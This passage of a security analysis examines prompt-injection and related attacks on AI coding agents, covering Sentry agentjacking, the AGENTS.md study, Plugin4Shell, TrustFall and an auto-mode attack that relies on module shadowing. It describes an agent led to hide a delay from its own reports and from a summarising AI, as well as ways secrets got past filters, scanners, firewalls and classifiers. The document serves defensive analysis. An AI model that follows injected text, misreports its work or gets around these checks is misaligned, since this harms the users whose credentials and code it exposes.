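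Hamiel concludes that most AI security is ordinary application and product security, because a model does nothing until someone builds it into an application. Lynch and Harang, whose own demonstrations relied heavily on prompt injection, agree that most AI vulnerabilities can't do much harm without conventional ones. PentesterLab (2026) studied a Git-related flaw in Claude Code's sandbox and concluded that agents often make old types of bug more interesting, because they turn text into file operations and Git commands.

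People can easily miss this when a product has "AI" in its name. SC Media linked the CodeRabbit theft to malicious prompts in data that the analysers fetched, but Amiet describes an ordinary program that Rubocop ran. A security team that also assumed malicious prompts were the cause might spend months on prompt filters and never check where its analysers run.

But Hamiel and Amiet chose their targets and looked for old flaws, so their cases can't show that old flaws are more common than prompt injection. Other researchers have looked for prompt injection and found many examples. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on tools vulnerable to it. By mid-month he had covered ten products and projects, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

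Nobody has compared AI companies with other young software companies, so these cases don't show that AI companies make more mistakes. Amiet partly blames developers' lack of security expertise. Wendy Nather of 1Password, a password-manager company, said on a panel her company held outside the conference that newcomers were repeating mistakes from years ago. Lack of expertise may explain why Qodo tried a list of forbidden settings twice, but it fits CodeRabbit less well, because CodeRabbit already knew it needed a sandbox.

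### Speed, access and who pays

Hamiel and Amiet also blame commercial pressure. ReversingLabs, a software security company that reported on their talk, quotes Hamiel as saying, "It's speed above everything else." He told The AI Summit that excitement about generative AI had led many vendors to add it to their products without reducing the risks. Customers then take on those risks through software they already use, sometimes without having chosen an AI tool.

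Buyers can judge a coding tool's speed and usefulness more easily than its security. During a free trial of CodeRabbit, a customer could see how quickly it reviewed a pull request and whether its comments were useful, but not that one analyser ran outside the sandbox. A vendor that spent a month checking its sandbox would therefore have little to show customers, while a competitor could spend the month on features that customers notice.

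The vendor also suffers only part of the harm if something goes wrong. If criminals had found CodeRabbit's key first, they could have put malware into its customers' software, which could have spread it to people who had never heard of CodeRabbit. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

Suppose a vendor could remove a 2% chance of a breach by delaying a launch, at a cost of $1 million in lost sales. The breach would cost $100 million in total, but only $5 million of that would fall on the vendor. The delay would save the vendor an expected $100,000, so the vendor has a financial reason to launch on time. But counting everyone's losses, the delay would save an expected $2 million, twice what it costs. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the vendor's share of the loss.

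That share could be large, since a company whose product exposed thousands of customers' private code might lose most of its business. CodeRabbit ran a programme that paid researchers to report flaws, and received Kudelski Security's report through it. A vendor unconcerned about its reputation would have had little reason to run one.

The evidence for the economic argument is also thin. It comes mainly from security practitioners, whose employers benefit when customers worry about security. They infer vendors' motives from the flaws they found, and no study has compared vendors that launched quickly with those that took longer. Some of the mistakes also saved hardly any time. CodeRabbit needed twelve hours to put Rubocop in the sandbox, and replacing a leaked key is usually quicker than building a feature. Commercial pressure may explain why nobody checked, but outsiders can't tell whether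 a company was rushed or simply forgot.

LLM coding tools get excessive access partly because they are built for general use. Hamiel calls generative AI "over-scoped", because the same system that answers questions about Shakespeare also helps to write code. A vendor selling an agent for any programming task can't know in advance which files and commands a customer will need, so it is easiest to allow all of them. ReversingLabs summarises his view as a default of "most privilege", the opposite of the principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

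Review tools have a narrower job, but CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge Pro both required permission to change code as well as read it. A tool that only comments on pull requests would not need to change code. The permission may support other features, but customers who only wanted comments still had to grant it.

Users also contribute to the problem. In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Marcus and Hamiel predict that many developers will give AI tools far more access than they should because it is convenient. Simakov says auto-run is common because approving every tool call is exhausting, and Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026) warns that developers who must approve everything start clicking without reading.

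Some of this access is worth the risk. An agent needs to run the tests to check its own repair, and O'Reilly, the technical publisher, points out that organisations have to give AI tools more access to sensitive systems to get more work from them. Hamiel doubts that organisations know what they are getting in return, but a developer who saves several hours a week may reasonably accept some risk. That doesn't justify the administrator key on Qodo's server, since there is no sign that reviewing a pull request required control of an entire AWS account.

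### Disagreement over who should fix the flaws

CodeRabbit and Qodo accepted responsibility for fixing the flaws Amiet reported. Vendors have been less willing to do so when an attack depends on the model following hostile text. *Takedown* included several issues that vendors called intended behaviour. Vendors explained their reasoning in more detail in their responses to named researchers.

Cursor's developers received at least two such reports in 2025. According to SC Media, Becca Lynch told the Black Hat audience that the developers had added optional safeguards instead of fixing the problems she reported. NVIDIA describes controls that let companies switch off auto-run, restrict it to approved commands, or run agents in isolated containers on Cursor's own servers. These controls make a company safer only if it knows about them and uses them.

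Zenity reported the Jira attack on 27 June, and Cursor's team replied three days later that it was "a known issue". They said that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk, and that they always advised users to review each server and use only those that access trusted content. They also recommended a file called .cursorignore, which lists files the agent should not read. Zenity recommends this file too, but considers it only a best-effort measure.

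The advice about trusted content is harder to follow than it sounds. Most companies would trust their own Jira because employees run it and use it every day. To see the danger, a developer would need to know that another department had connected Jira to Zendesk, so customers' emails became tickets. Cursor's vendor can't know this, so someone inside the company has to trace where the text comes from before connecting the tool.

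OpenAI had a stronger case when NVIDIA reported an attack on Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious package that rewrote the agent's rules file. OpenAI received the report on 1 July 2025 and decided on 19 August to make no changes. It concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk from a malicious package, because someone who controls a package can already run code when a project uses it. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment but still thought the ability to redirect an agent deserved attention.

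Many developers will recognise the vendors' argument that opening a stranger's project and installing its packages was dangerous long before coding agents existed. In NVIDIA's successful attack on Cursor, the malicious code ran when the agent installed a package named in a pull request. A developer who tested that pull request by hand would have installed the same package, with the same result. Users also choose whether to turn on auto-run and which data sources to connect. The Anthropic agent that ran NVIDIA's first command was a demonstration release, and Anthropic warned about prompt injection in the documentation and told people to run the agent only in an isolated environment.

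This argument is strongest when the attacker could already run code, as in the Codex case. It is much weaker for the Jira attack, where the attacker needed only a support desk's address. No earlier issue tracker would have searched a developer's files in response to instructions in a customer's email. The user did turn on auto-run and connect Jira, but the vendor offered both features for this kind of work.

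According to Tenet, as reported by Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings the day it received them but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry had a point, because its service delivers error reports and can't reliably tell which sentences an agent will obey. Tenet places the weakness in how agents handle the output of their tools, and Forkast reports that Jira and the monitoring services Datadog and PagerDuty have the same exposure. But the agents' vendors can't fix it completely either while their models remain open to prompt injection, so a company that uses Sentry with an agent has to manage the remaining risk itself.

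Amiet wrote in August 2025 that other companies he and Hamiel had contacted never replied, and that their products were still vulnerable. Hamiel told the Black Hat audience that AI vendors claimed to take security seriously while offering no way to report a flaw. The researchers did not publicly name the companies or say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how common this was. Disagreement about responsibility doesn't excuse a failure to reply, because a vendor has to read a report before it can decide whether the problem is its own.

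### Which causes will last

As long as products use the present kind of language model, there will be no special characters to escape, and attacks will be easy to rephrase. Output will probably also keep varying between runs. A vendor could make a model give the same output for identical input, but the code, tickets and web pages that an agent reads change constantly, and an attacker can change some of them deliberately.

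The failures at CodeRabbit and Qodo came from ordinary immaturity in security practice. Both companies eventually fixed the flaws Amiet reported, without any advance in AI research. Other vendors can put their tools in a sandbox, replace leaked keys promptly and publish an address for security reports. These mistakes should become rarer as vendors gain experience, but not through the passage of time alone. Amiet found a new way into Qodo Merge Pro a year after his first report on Qodo's software.

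Disputes over responsibility and problems with incentives are not specific to LLMs, and they may not go away with time. A vendor that bears little of the cost of a breach will have the same reason to hurry in five years. That could change if large customers refused to buy products without evidence of testing, or if contracts or laws made vendors pay for more of the damage. Agreement about who checks what would also help, but it wouldn't enable Sentry or Cursor to remove prompt injection.

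The curable faults probably cause most of the damage that companies could prevent now, because they often determine what an attacker can reach after an injection succeeds. Simakov's first attack would have obtained nothing if the repository had contained no login token. Blocking connections to unknown websites would have closed one way of sending the token out, but she also described a way that doesn't need an unknown website. Cursor could write the token in a comment on the Jira ticket, and a company that had linked Jira and Zendesk in both directions might then send that comment to the customer who wrote the email. The company can't block that path without limiting either what Cursor reads or its ability to answer tickets, and answering tickets may be why the company connected Cursor to Jira.

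## Which inputs are uncontrolled, outside and inside the organisation?

A company that connects an agent to its issue tracker may be letting the agent read its customers' email, as in Zenity's attack through Jira. The tracker's name gives no hint of this, and neither does its login page. To find out, someone has to ask three questions about the tracker, and the same questions work for any other input:

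1. Who can write to it?
2. Who reviews changes before the model reads them?
3. Can an outsider's words reach it through another system?

The third question matters because an input is also uncontrolled if it takes in unreviewed text from another uncontrolled input. An analyst therefore has to repeat the questions for every system that supplies text to that input. Suppose only employees can edit a company's wiki, but a program adds summaries of sales calls to it every night. A customer who read an instruction aloud on a call might get it into the wiki, so an agent that reads the wiki is reading uncontrolled input.

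A list of people who can read the input doesn't answer the first question, because other people may be able to write to it. A public contact form, for example, lets anyone add a record to a database that only five employees can open. Using the list of readers is an easy mistake, because companies usually have one already from restricting who can see confidential material.

A review counts only if the reviewer sees the same text that the model later reads. Reviewers don't see hidden text, and an automatic update can change the text after the review.

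In the definition of uncontrolled input, "outside the owner's authority" also covers some insiders. An agent acting for a senior engineer can reach files that a contractor at the same company can't, so the contractor's text is uncontrolled input to that agent.

### Web pages and public repositories

Web pages are clearly uncontrolled, because anyone can publish one and nobody at the company reviews it. When an agent searches the web, the developer doesn't choose which pages it reads. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists search poisoning as a separate route, in which an attacker plants instructions on a page that a search engine will index.

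A browsing agent can also let a web page reach systems that the internet can't reach directly. Microsoft (2026) found such a route in AutoGen Studio, a program for building prototype agents, and named it AutoJack. If a browsing agent displayed a hostile page, the page could reach an MCP connection on the same computer and start programs there. Because the agent runs locally, requests from the pages it opens count as local traffic, so a connection that accepts only local traffic is less private than developers often assume.

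Public repositories are harder to deal with, because developers have good reasons to show an agent code they don't trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a demonstration that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published in July 2026. In their scenario, an attacker hides instructions in the files of an open-source library, and a developer asks Claude Code or Codex to check the library for security problems. The library's documentation presents a script as a routine part of its security checks.

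Both agents have a mode in which they run a command without asking for approval when they judge it safe. They judged the script safe and ran it, which started a hidden program. The attack worked with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The developer in this scenario was being careful by following the common recommendation to check third-party code for flaws. A company rule that developers use agents only on trusted repositories would be hard to apply here, because someone who asks an agent to check a repository doesn't yet know whether to trust it.

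### Issues, pull requests and hidden text

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and lists that also allows comments that don't appear on the formatted page. A model usually receives the raw text, including those comments.

In a report on automated build systems, Microsoft (2026) describes an unidentified person who hid instructions in such a comment, in an issue on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot handled every new issue there and could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which instructions worked before disclosing or exploiting them. This shows that someone was trying the technique on a working system, but the person may have been a researcher, and a test on a copy doesn't show that anyone lost data.

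An instruction in a public issue can also affect private code. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which a hidden comment led an agent to fetch private data. The agent's access token covered every repository the user had authorised, and its settings let it read files without approval.

An attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing development work, shows the same weakness inside a company. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, reports that Manifold Security published the attack on 21 July 2026. Manifold's researchers hid text in the description of an ordinary-looking pull request. A reviewer using a browser would not have seen it, but the reviewer's coding agent read it and leaked data from projects it had no reason to access. Microsoft had built a safeguard, but it missed one route, according to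 *Invisible Ink*. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) notes that the agent acts with the developer's permissions.

Many Azure DevOps projects are private, so an attacker may need an account. That rules out most strangers, but not a contractor who can open pull requests in one project. If the contractor asks a colleague to review a pull request, and the colleague's agent can read five other projects, the contractor may be able to get material from all five. The company could have checked both people's permissions and found nothing wrong.

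Attackers can also hide text with special characters. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, warns about zero-width characters, which are invisible, and bidirectional controls, which change the order in which characters appear. A person and a model can therefore read the same line differently. OWASP recommends scanning code, commits and agents' output for both kinds of character.

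This scan should be more reliable than a filter for hostile wording, because the characters form a short, known list. It still needs exceptions, since some emoji contain a zero-width character and Arabic or Hebrew text can contain bidirectional controls. It also doesn't detect instructions written in visible text, and an attacker may not need to hide them, because developers rarely read every line of a library's documentation.

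A model that accepts images can often read the words in them, so a screenshot attached to a bug report could contain an instruction in type too small or faint for a person to notice. A scan for special characters would miss it. Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy includes instructions in screenshots and diagrams, but they don't describe a case. The risk exists only if the product passes attachments to the model, which a company can check with a harmless test image.

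### Packages and the rules file

A package can influence an agent through its code or through the text that comes with it. In NVIDIA's AGENTS.md study, which concerned code, researchers wrote a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library they had made malicious. They asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access switched off.

When Codex built the program, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex. If not, it behaved normally, so a developer who tested it by hand would have noticed nothing. Inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and leave the delay out of its reports. Codex followed them.

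The file also told Codex to add a code comment asking any AI that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay. The summarising agent would receive that instruction through Codex's code, without reading the rules file. A company that trusted its own agents' output would have no reason to check the comment.

OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to what a malicious package can already do. That is a good argument about the amount of damage. The library could have edited the greeting program directly, and in a less isolated environment it could have stolen credentials without an agent's help.

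The study is still a reason for a company to classify its rules file as uncontrolled input, even if every change to AGENTS.md in its repository requires approval. In NVIDIA's test, the library created the file during the build, so the repository's approval process didn't cover it. Anyone who could change a package used in the build could also write the agent's instructions.

OpenAI's argument doesn't apply to text that an agent reads without running the package, such as the changelogs and release notes that OWASP lists. An agent may read these to check whether an upgrade is safe, so whoever writes them can address the agent before the company has installed anything.

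An agent can also choose a package that nobody at the company has heard of. Models sometimes generate names for packages that don't exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these names and register malicious packages under them. An inventory of current packages wouldn't include such packages, so a company also needs to know whether the agent can install new ones.

### Tool descriptions and plugins

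Tool poisoning is possible because an MCP server's owner writes the descriptions of its tools, and users rarely see them. Microsoft (2025) warns that the owner of a hosted server can also change a description after the customer has approved it, which some researchers call a "rug pull".

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* gives a hypothetical example from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside service to add details to invoices. The service keeps its visible name and summary but changes the tool's description to instruct the agent to collect data on unpaid invoices and include it in the request. The user still gets the expected result. The example shows why approving a server once is not enough. OWASP recommends saving a copy of each description and comparing it with later versions.

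Marketplaces for plugins and skills try to prevent such changes by pinning. Each version of a project's code has a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies it. Reviewers approve one version, the marketplace records its hash, and agents should then install only that version.

Researchers at Air Security showed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved version of a plugin but never checked which version had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The agents used git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks like a commit hash. If a name could refer to either, git chooses the branch. The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had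 a slightly different flaw with the same result.

Air Security's researchers, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a plugin to a new approved version, the attacker's code can reach people who installed the plugin long before. The attack works without the model following hostile text, so training a model to resist prompt injection would not stop it.

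GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit hashes, but plugins can also be hosted on Bitbucket or a company's own servers, which allow such names. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this protection in its response, and the researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.

The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. Air Security has some evidence that this is achievable. In earlier research, it built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before being removed. It also found 925 skills that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, which together reached 134,000 agents. Neither figure measures attacks through Plugin4Shell, and Air Security sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected.

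Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Constantin says the fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the approved one.

The marketplace did review changes to its plugins, so a company that asked who reviewed those changes would have received a correct answer. The company would also have needed to ask what forced the agent to use the reviewed version.

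Some malicious plugins work without exploiting a technical flaw. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns about plugins with names very similar to those of popular ones, and about pages that tell users to install a "helper" program that is malware. In a post on malicious plugins, Chandran and Kavitha of the security company CyberProof describe a live incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent delivered and ran an attack that stole credentials.

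### Error reports and other internal stores

Sentry, the crash-reporting service that Tenet Security used in June 2026 for what it calls "agentjacking", accepts reports from outsiders even though it looks like an internal system. It looks internal because each company has its own account, and outsiders can't read the reports in it. But the crashes often happen in the browsers of people visiting the company's website, and those browsers need permission to send reports. Sentry therefore gives each project a key, called a DSN, that allows sending reports but not reading them. Websites include the key in code that any visitor can inspect.

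In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), an attacker uses this key to send a false error report, part of which looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the false advice as genuine and runs the attacker's package with the developer's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the attacker could send the same report to thousands of projects.

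Any visitor to the website can write to Sentry, so it fails the test at the first question. Nobody reviews the reports before the agent reads them. A security team that checked only who could log in to the account would have found a short list of employees and missed the website's visitors.

Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, which means they would accept a false error report. The figure does not show how many had an agent reading Sentry. The evidence that agents act on such reports comes from a smaller test, in which more than 100 did so. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says these agents were at more than 100 companies, including one of the hundred largest in the United States.

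An analyst who relies on a common description of attackers could miss this route. The weakest attacker that Maloyan and Namiot consider can post issues and publish web pages but can't access private repositories or systems that require a login. That description fits Tenet's attacker, since a DSN doesn't let anyone log in to Sentry. But an analyst could easily conclude from it that this attacker can't influence what a private system contains.

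Text also tends to lose the record of where it came from when it enters an internal store. An email from a stranger looks suspicious in an inbox. Once Zendesk has copied it into Jira, it is a ticket with a number and a priority, and an agent receives it from the company's own tracker. If the agent then summarises the ticket on the wiki, the stranger's words may appear under an employee's name.

Databases can also contain uncontrolled input, even when programmers have protected them against SQL injection. A parameterised query can safely store hostile text entered as a surname, but it leaves the text unchanged for an agent that later reads the table to find out why some orders failed. Any column that customers fill in, such as delivery instructions or a company name, is uncontrolled input to that agent.

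Agents that save notes between sessions create another internal store. If an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves a sentence from it as a useful fact, the sentence can influence its work on Friday, when nobody remembers the page. Maloyan and Namiot call this memory poisoning. The notes appear trustworthy because the company's own agent wrote them.

### The full inventory

The table applies the test to the main inputs of a coding agent. The second column gives typical answers, which a company would have to replace with its own. For example, if a company runs its own package registry, far fewer people may be able to change a package.

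| Source | Who can write to it | How it reaches the model | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From outside** | | | |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish a page | The agent searches the web or opens a link | AutoJack |
| Public repositories | The owner and anyone whose changes the owner accepts | The agent reads code, comments and documentation | AI Now Institute's test of Claude Code and Codex |
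| Issues and pull requests | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The developer asks for a fix or a review | Azure DevOps |
| Packages and their documentation | The package's maintainers, or someone who has taken over an account | The agent installs the package or reads its release notes | NVIDIA's AGENTS.md study |
| MCP servers and tool descriptions | The server's owner, including after approval | The software loads descriptions and adds tool results to the context | Microsoft's finance example (an illustration) |
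| Plugins and skills | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the repository | The agent installs or updates them, sometimes in the background | Plugin4Shell |
| Images and invisible characters | Anyone who can supply a file or text containing them | The model receives the image or the raw text | Hidden comment in a GitHub issue (no image case) |
| **From inside** | | | |
| Logs and error reports | Anyone whose actions or messages the software records | The agent investigates a fault | Agentjacking |
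| Customer tickets | Customers, and often anyone with the support address | The agent reads the tracker | Zenity's attack through Jira |
| Database rows | Customers and partners who fill in forms | The agent runs a query | None |
| Wikis and email | Employees, correspondents and programs that copy text in | The agent searches for background information | Zenity's emailed instructions to a Copilot Studio agent |
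| Commit history | Past and present contributors, and agents | The agent looks up why someone changed the code | None |
| Rules files | Contributors, packages that run during a build, and the agent | The software loads them as instructions | NVIDIA's AGENTS.md study |
| Saved agent memory | The agent, using anything it has read | The software loads it in a later session | None |
| Output of other agents | Anyone who can influence those agents | One agent passes its work to another | The comment for the summariser in NVIDIA's study |

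An input can be unsafe even if no one has documented an attack through it. An agent processes text from a database row the same way it processes text from a Sentry report. Researchers may have found Sentry easier to test because its keys are public. OWASP warns that messages an agent writes in the commit history can influence later agents, but it gives no example.

### Lists by technique and lists by source

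Drawing on 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot instead classify attacks by how hostile text arrives, what form it takes and how the attack persists or spreads. One attack can belong to several categories, so a poisoned rules file is both a repository attack and a way for the attack to persist. They report 42 techniques in the abstract and 31 in the introduction, and list about 33 in the taxonomy, depending on how one counts the headings. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many ways in there are, but the categories are still useful.

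OWASP lists the sources from which a coding agent takes text, including issues, pull requests, documentation, error traces, changelogs, web pages and the responses of MCP servers. Error traces matter most here because they would have led a security team to Sentry. Maloyan and Namiot's delivery routes cover repositories, documentation, web content and attacks on MCP, but not error traces. They say elsewhere that agents should treat every tool response as untrusted, which covers Sentry in principle. But a team that went through their delivery routes one at a time could finish without asking who writes its error reports.

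A list of attack techniques will always have gaps of this kind, because it includes only attacks someone has already thought of. A company can list its input sources from its own connections and permissions, before anyone has invented the attack. That list stays the same when an attacker finds a new way to phrase an instruction. Each source also has an owner who can answer the three questions, and the company can disconnect the source if the answers are bad.

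A company can't just copy OWASP's list, because it leaves out database rows, customer tickets, wikis and saved memory, and no general list could include the connection between one company's Zendesk and its Jira. Someone has to check the company's integrations and trace the text in them back to the people who write it.

A list by source also has weaknesses. It treats each input separately, so it can miss attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. It can also miss attacks on the connection itself, such as intercepting the traffic between an agent and an MCP server. Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy includes both, and it is more useful to a tester, who needs to know what to try once the inventory has identified an uncontrolled source. For an issue tracker, the tester could try visible instructions, hidden comments, encoded text and a screenshot, because a safeguard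 that catches one of these may miss the others.

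## How does uncontrolled input turn into damage?

An inventory of uncontrolled inputs shows where hostile text can enter, but the text does no harm until something acts on it. To judge how dangerous an input is, an analyst has to trace its text to the sinks it can reach. Most of the harm that researchers have demonstrated comes through four kinds of path: the agent sends out a secret, runs a command or installs a package, changes a file that later sessions load, or passes a false result to a person or another system. One attack can use several of these paths. Most of the known cases come from researchers attacking systems they controlled, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common.

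### Secrets sent out through permitted channels

To steal a secret, an attacker needs the agent to read it and then put it somewhere the attacker can see. Blocking unknown websites doesn't prevent this if the attacker can read something the agent is allowed to write, such as the Jira comment in Simakov's example.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University used GitHub both to send instructions to AI agents and to receive the leaked credentials. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review would check. The agent ran commands on the machine doing the review and posted two credentials as "findings" in a comment on the pull request. Google's Gemini agent posted its own API key in an issue comment. The attacker needed no server, and opening a pull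 request or an issue could be enough to start an agent.

GitHub's Copilot agent had three protections against this kind of theft, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed secrets from the environment of the commands Copilot ran, but the commands could still read the secrets from the program that launched them. A scanner checked the output for secrets, but didn't detect them once the agent had encoded them. A firewall restricted network connections, but it had to let the agent push code to GitHub, so the agent sent the secrets out in an ordinary push. GitHub first called this a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid Guan $500.

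A list of approved websites can fail in a similar way, because it doesn't control which account on a site receives the data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default connect only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to that domain with an attacker's API key. The attacker could download the files from their own Anthropic account.

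Attackers can extract private data through even a very narrow channel. Claude's chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which stopped attackers from getting it to put private data into an address. Ayush Paul found that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following links in order, so the site's owner could read the name from the sequence of requests. Each request conveys one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a 12-letter name takes 12 requests and a random 128-bit key would take about 28. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

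Data can leave through channels that don't look like a way to send anything. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online workspaces for developers. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security showed that instructions hidden in the description could lead Copilot to read a file containing an access token. The token then left in a request for a schema, a file that describes the correct format of another file. A list of the agent's tools would probably not have included schema downloads as a sink. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

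### Code that arrives after the review

An agent that can run commands gives the attacker a more direct path to causing damage. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed in July 2026 that this path can work even when the agent is reviewing third-party code for security. In a demonstration from June 2026, the harmful command was not even in the repository.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes the demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. A developer copies an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup instructions, installs the listed packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message that names an initialisation command. The agent runs that command, as most developers would.

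The command starts a script that looks up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The script then runs the contents of that record as a command, which opens a connection to the attacker's machine. The attacker can then use the connection to run commands as the developer.

A scan of the repository couldn't find the harmful command, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht also claim that no human reviewer would see the payload. This is true of the command, but the script openly ran whatever text it had downloaded, and an experienced reviewer would question that line. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks commands automatically, had a default rule against downloading and running outside code, according to a March 2026 post by Willison. In the demonstration, however, the agent ran the short command in the error message,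 and that command started the script containing the dangerous line.

Closer reading would therefore help, but it wouldn't be enough, because the model can judge only what it sees when it checks, and the harm depends on what the computer runs later. An agent could read the script, look up the record and find a harmless value, and the script could still fetch a different one a second later. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single chain and give no success rate, so their work doesn't show how often an agent would carry it out.

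### Programs that start before the model

The software around the model can also do harm without the model's involvement. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, concerns MCP servers that run as helper programs on the developer's machine. A file in the project lists each helper and the command that starts it. The researchers tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. All four show a trust prompt for the project's folder, with yes as the default answer. Once the developer pressed Enter, a hostile project could start its own helper with the developer's full privileges.

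At that point the model had not yet reasoned about the project, so its resistance to prompt injection made no difference. The helper could read login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects, because nothing confined it to the folder the developer had agreed to trust.

The prompts gave developers different amounts of information. Gemini CLI listed the helpers by name, and Cursor CLI warned about MCP in general terms, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI only asked whether to trust the folder. Earlier versions of Claude Code had warned that a project could run code through MCP and offered to open it with MCP switched off.

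Anthropic declined the report because it regards trusting a folder as consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that developers can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. Claude Code's handling of another setting supports this argument, because a project that tries to switch off the agent's permission checks triggers a red warning that defaults to no. That setting only lets the model act more freely, whereas a helper program runs regardless of what the model decides.

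Consent is an even weaker defence in an automated pipeline that builds and tests each proposed change to a project. Claude Code runs there without a terminal, so the trust prompt never appears. In Adversa AI's test on its own repository, a helper sent out the pipeline's environment variables, including a planted secret, within seconds of the start. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that an outside contributor could supply the hostile file in a pull request. Whoever set up the pipeline chose to run an agent on outsiders' changes, but may not have known that a project file could start programs. How much the attacker gets depends on which secrets the pipeline makes available to such runs.

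### An attack without a hostile instruction

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which had just become the default on most plans. During the attack, the model reasoned about each step and made mostly sensible decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the mode replaces approval prompts with a classifier, which checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

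The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger asked the agent to summarise a web page. The site rejected Claude's page-reading tool, so Claude used a command-line program and received an archive containing encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the supplied decoder and wrote its own in Python.

Rehberger had planned for that refusal. When a Python program loads a module, which is a file of reusable code, it looks in the local folder first. The archive contained a file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules, so Claude's harmless decoder loaded the attacker's file, which downloaded and ran another program. Programmers have known about this problem, called module shadowing, for decades.

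Rehberger tested three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. The results show that the attack was repeatable, but five runs are too few to establish a rate. Four successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack, but not comprehensive.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) first treated the attack as prompt injection. A commenter then pointed out that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called the attack a "confused environment attack", because the files and software around the agent caused the exploit.

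The distinction affects how much we can conclude from a test of prompt injection. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published an outside evaluation in which all 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection failed against its newest models in auto mode. That result doesn't contradict Rehberger's, because a model can ignore every hostile instruction and still run its own code in a folder that an attacker has filled with files.

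In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode's classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

### Changes that affect later sessions

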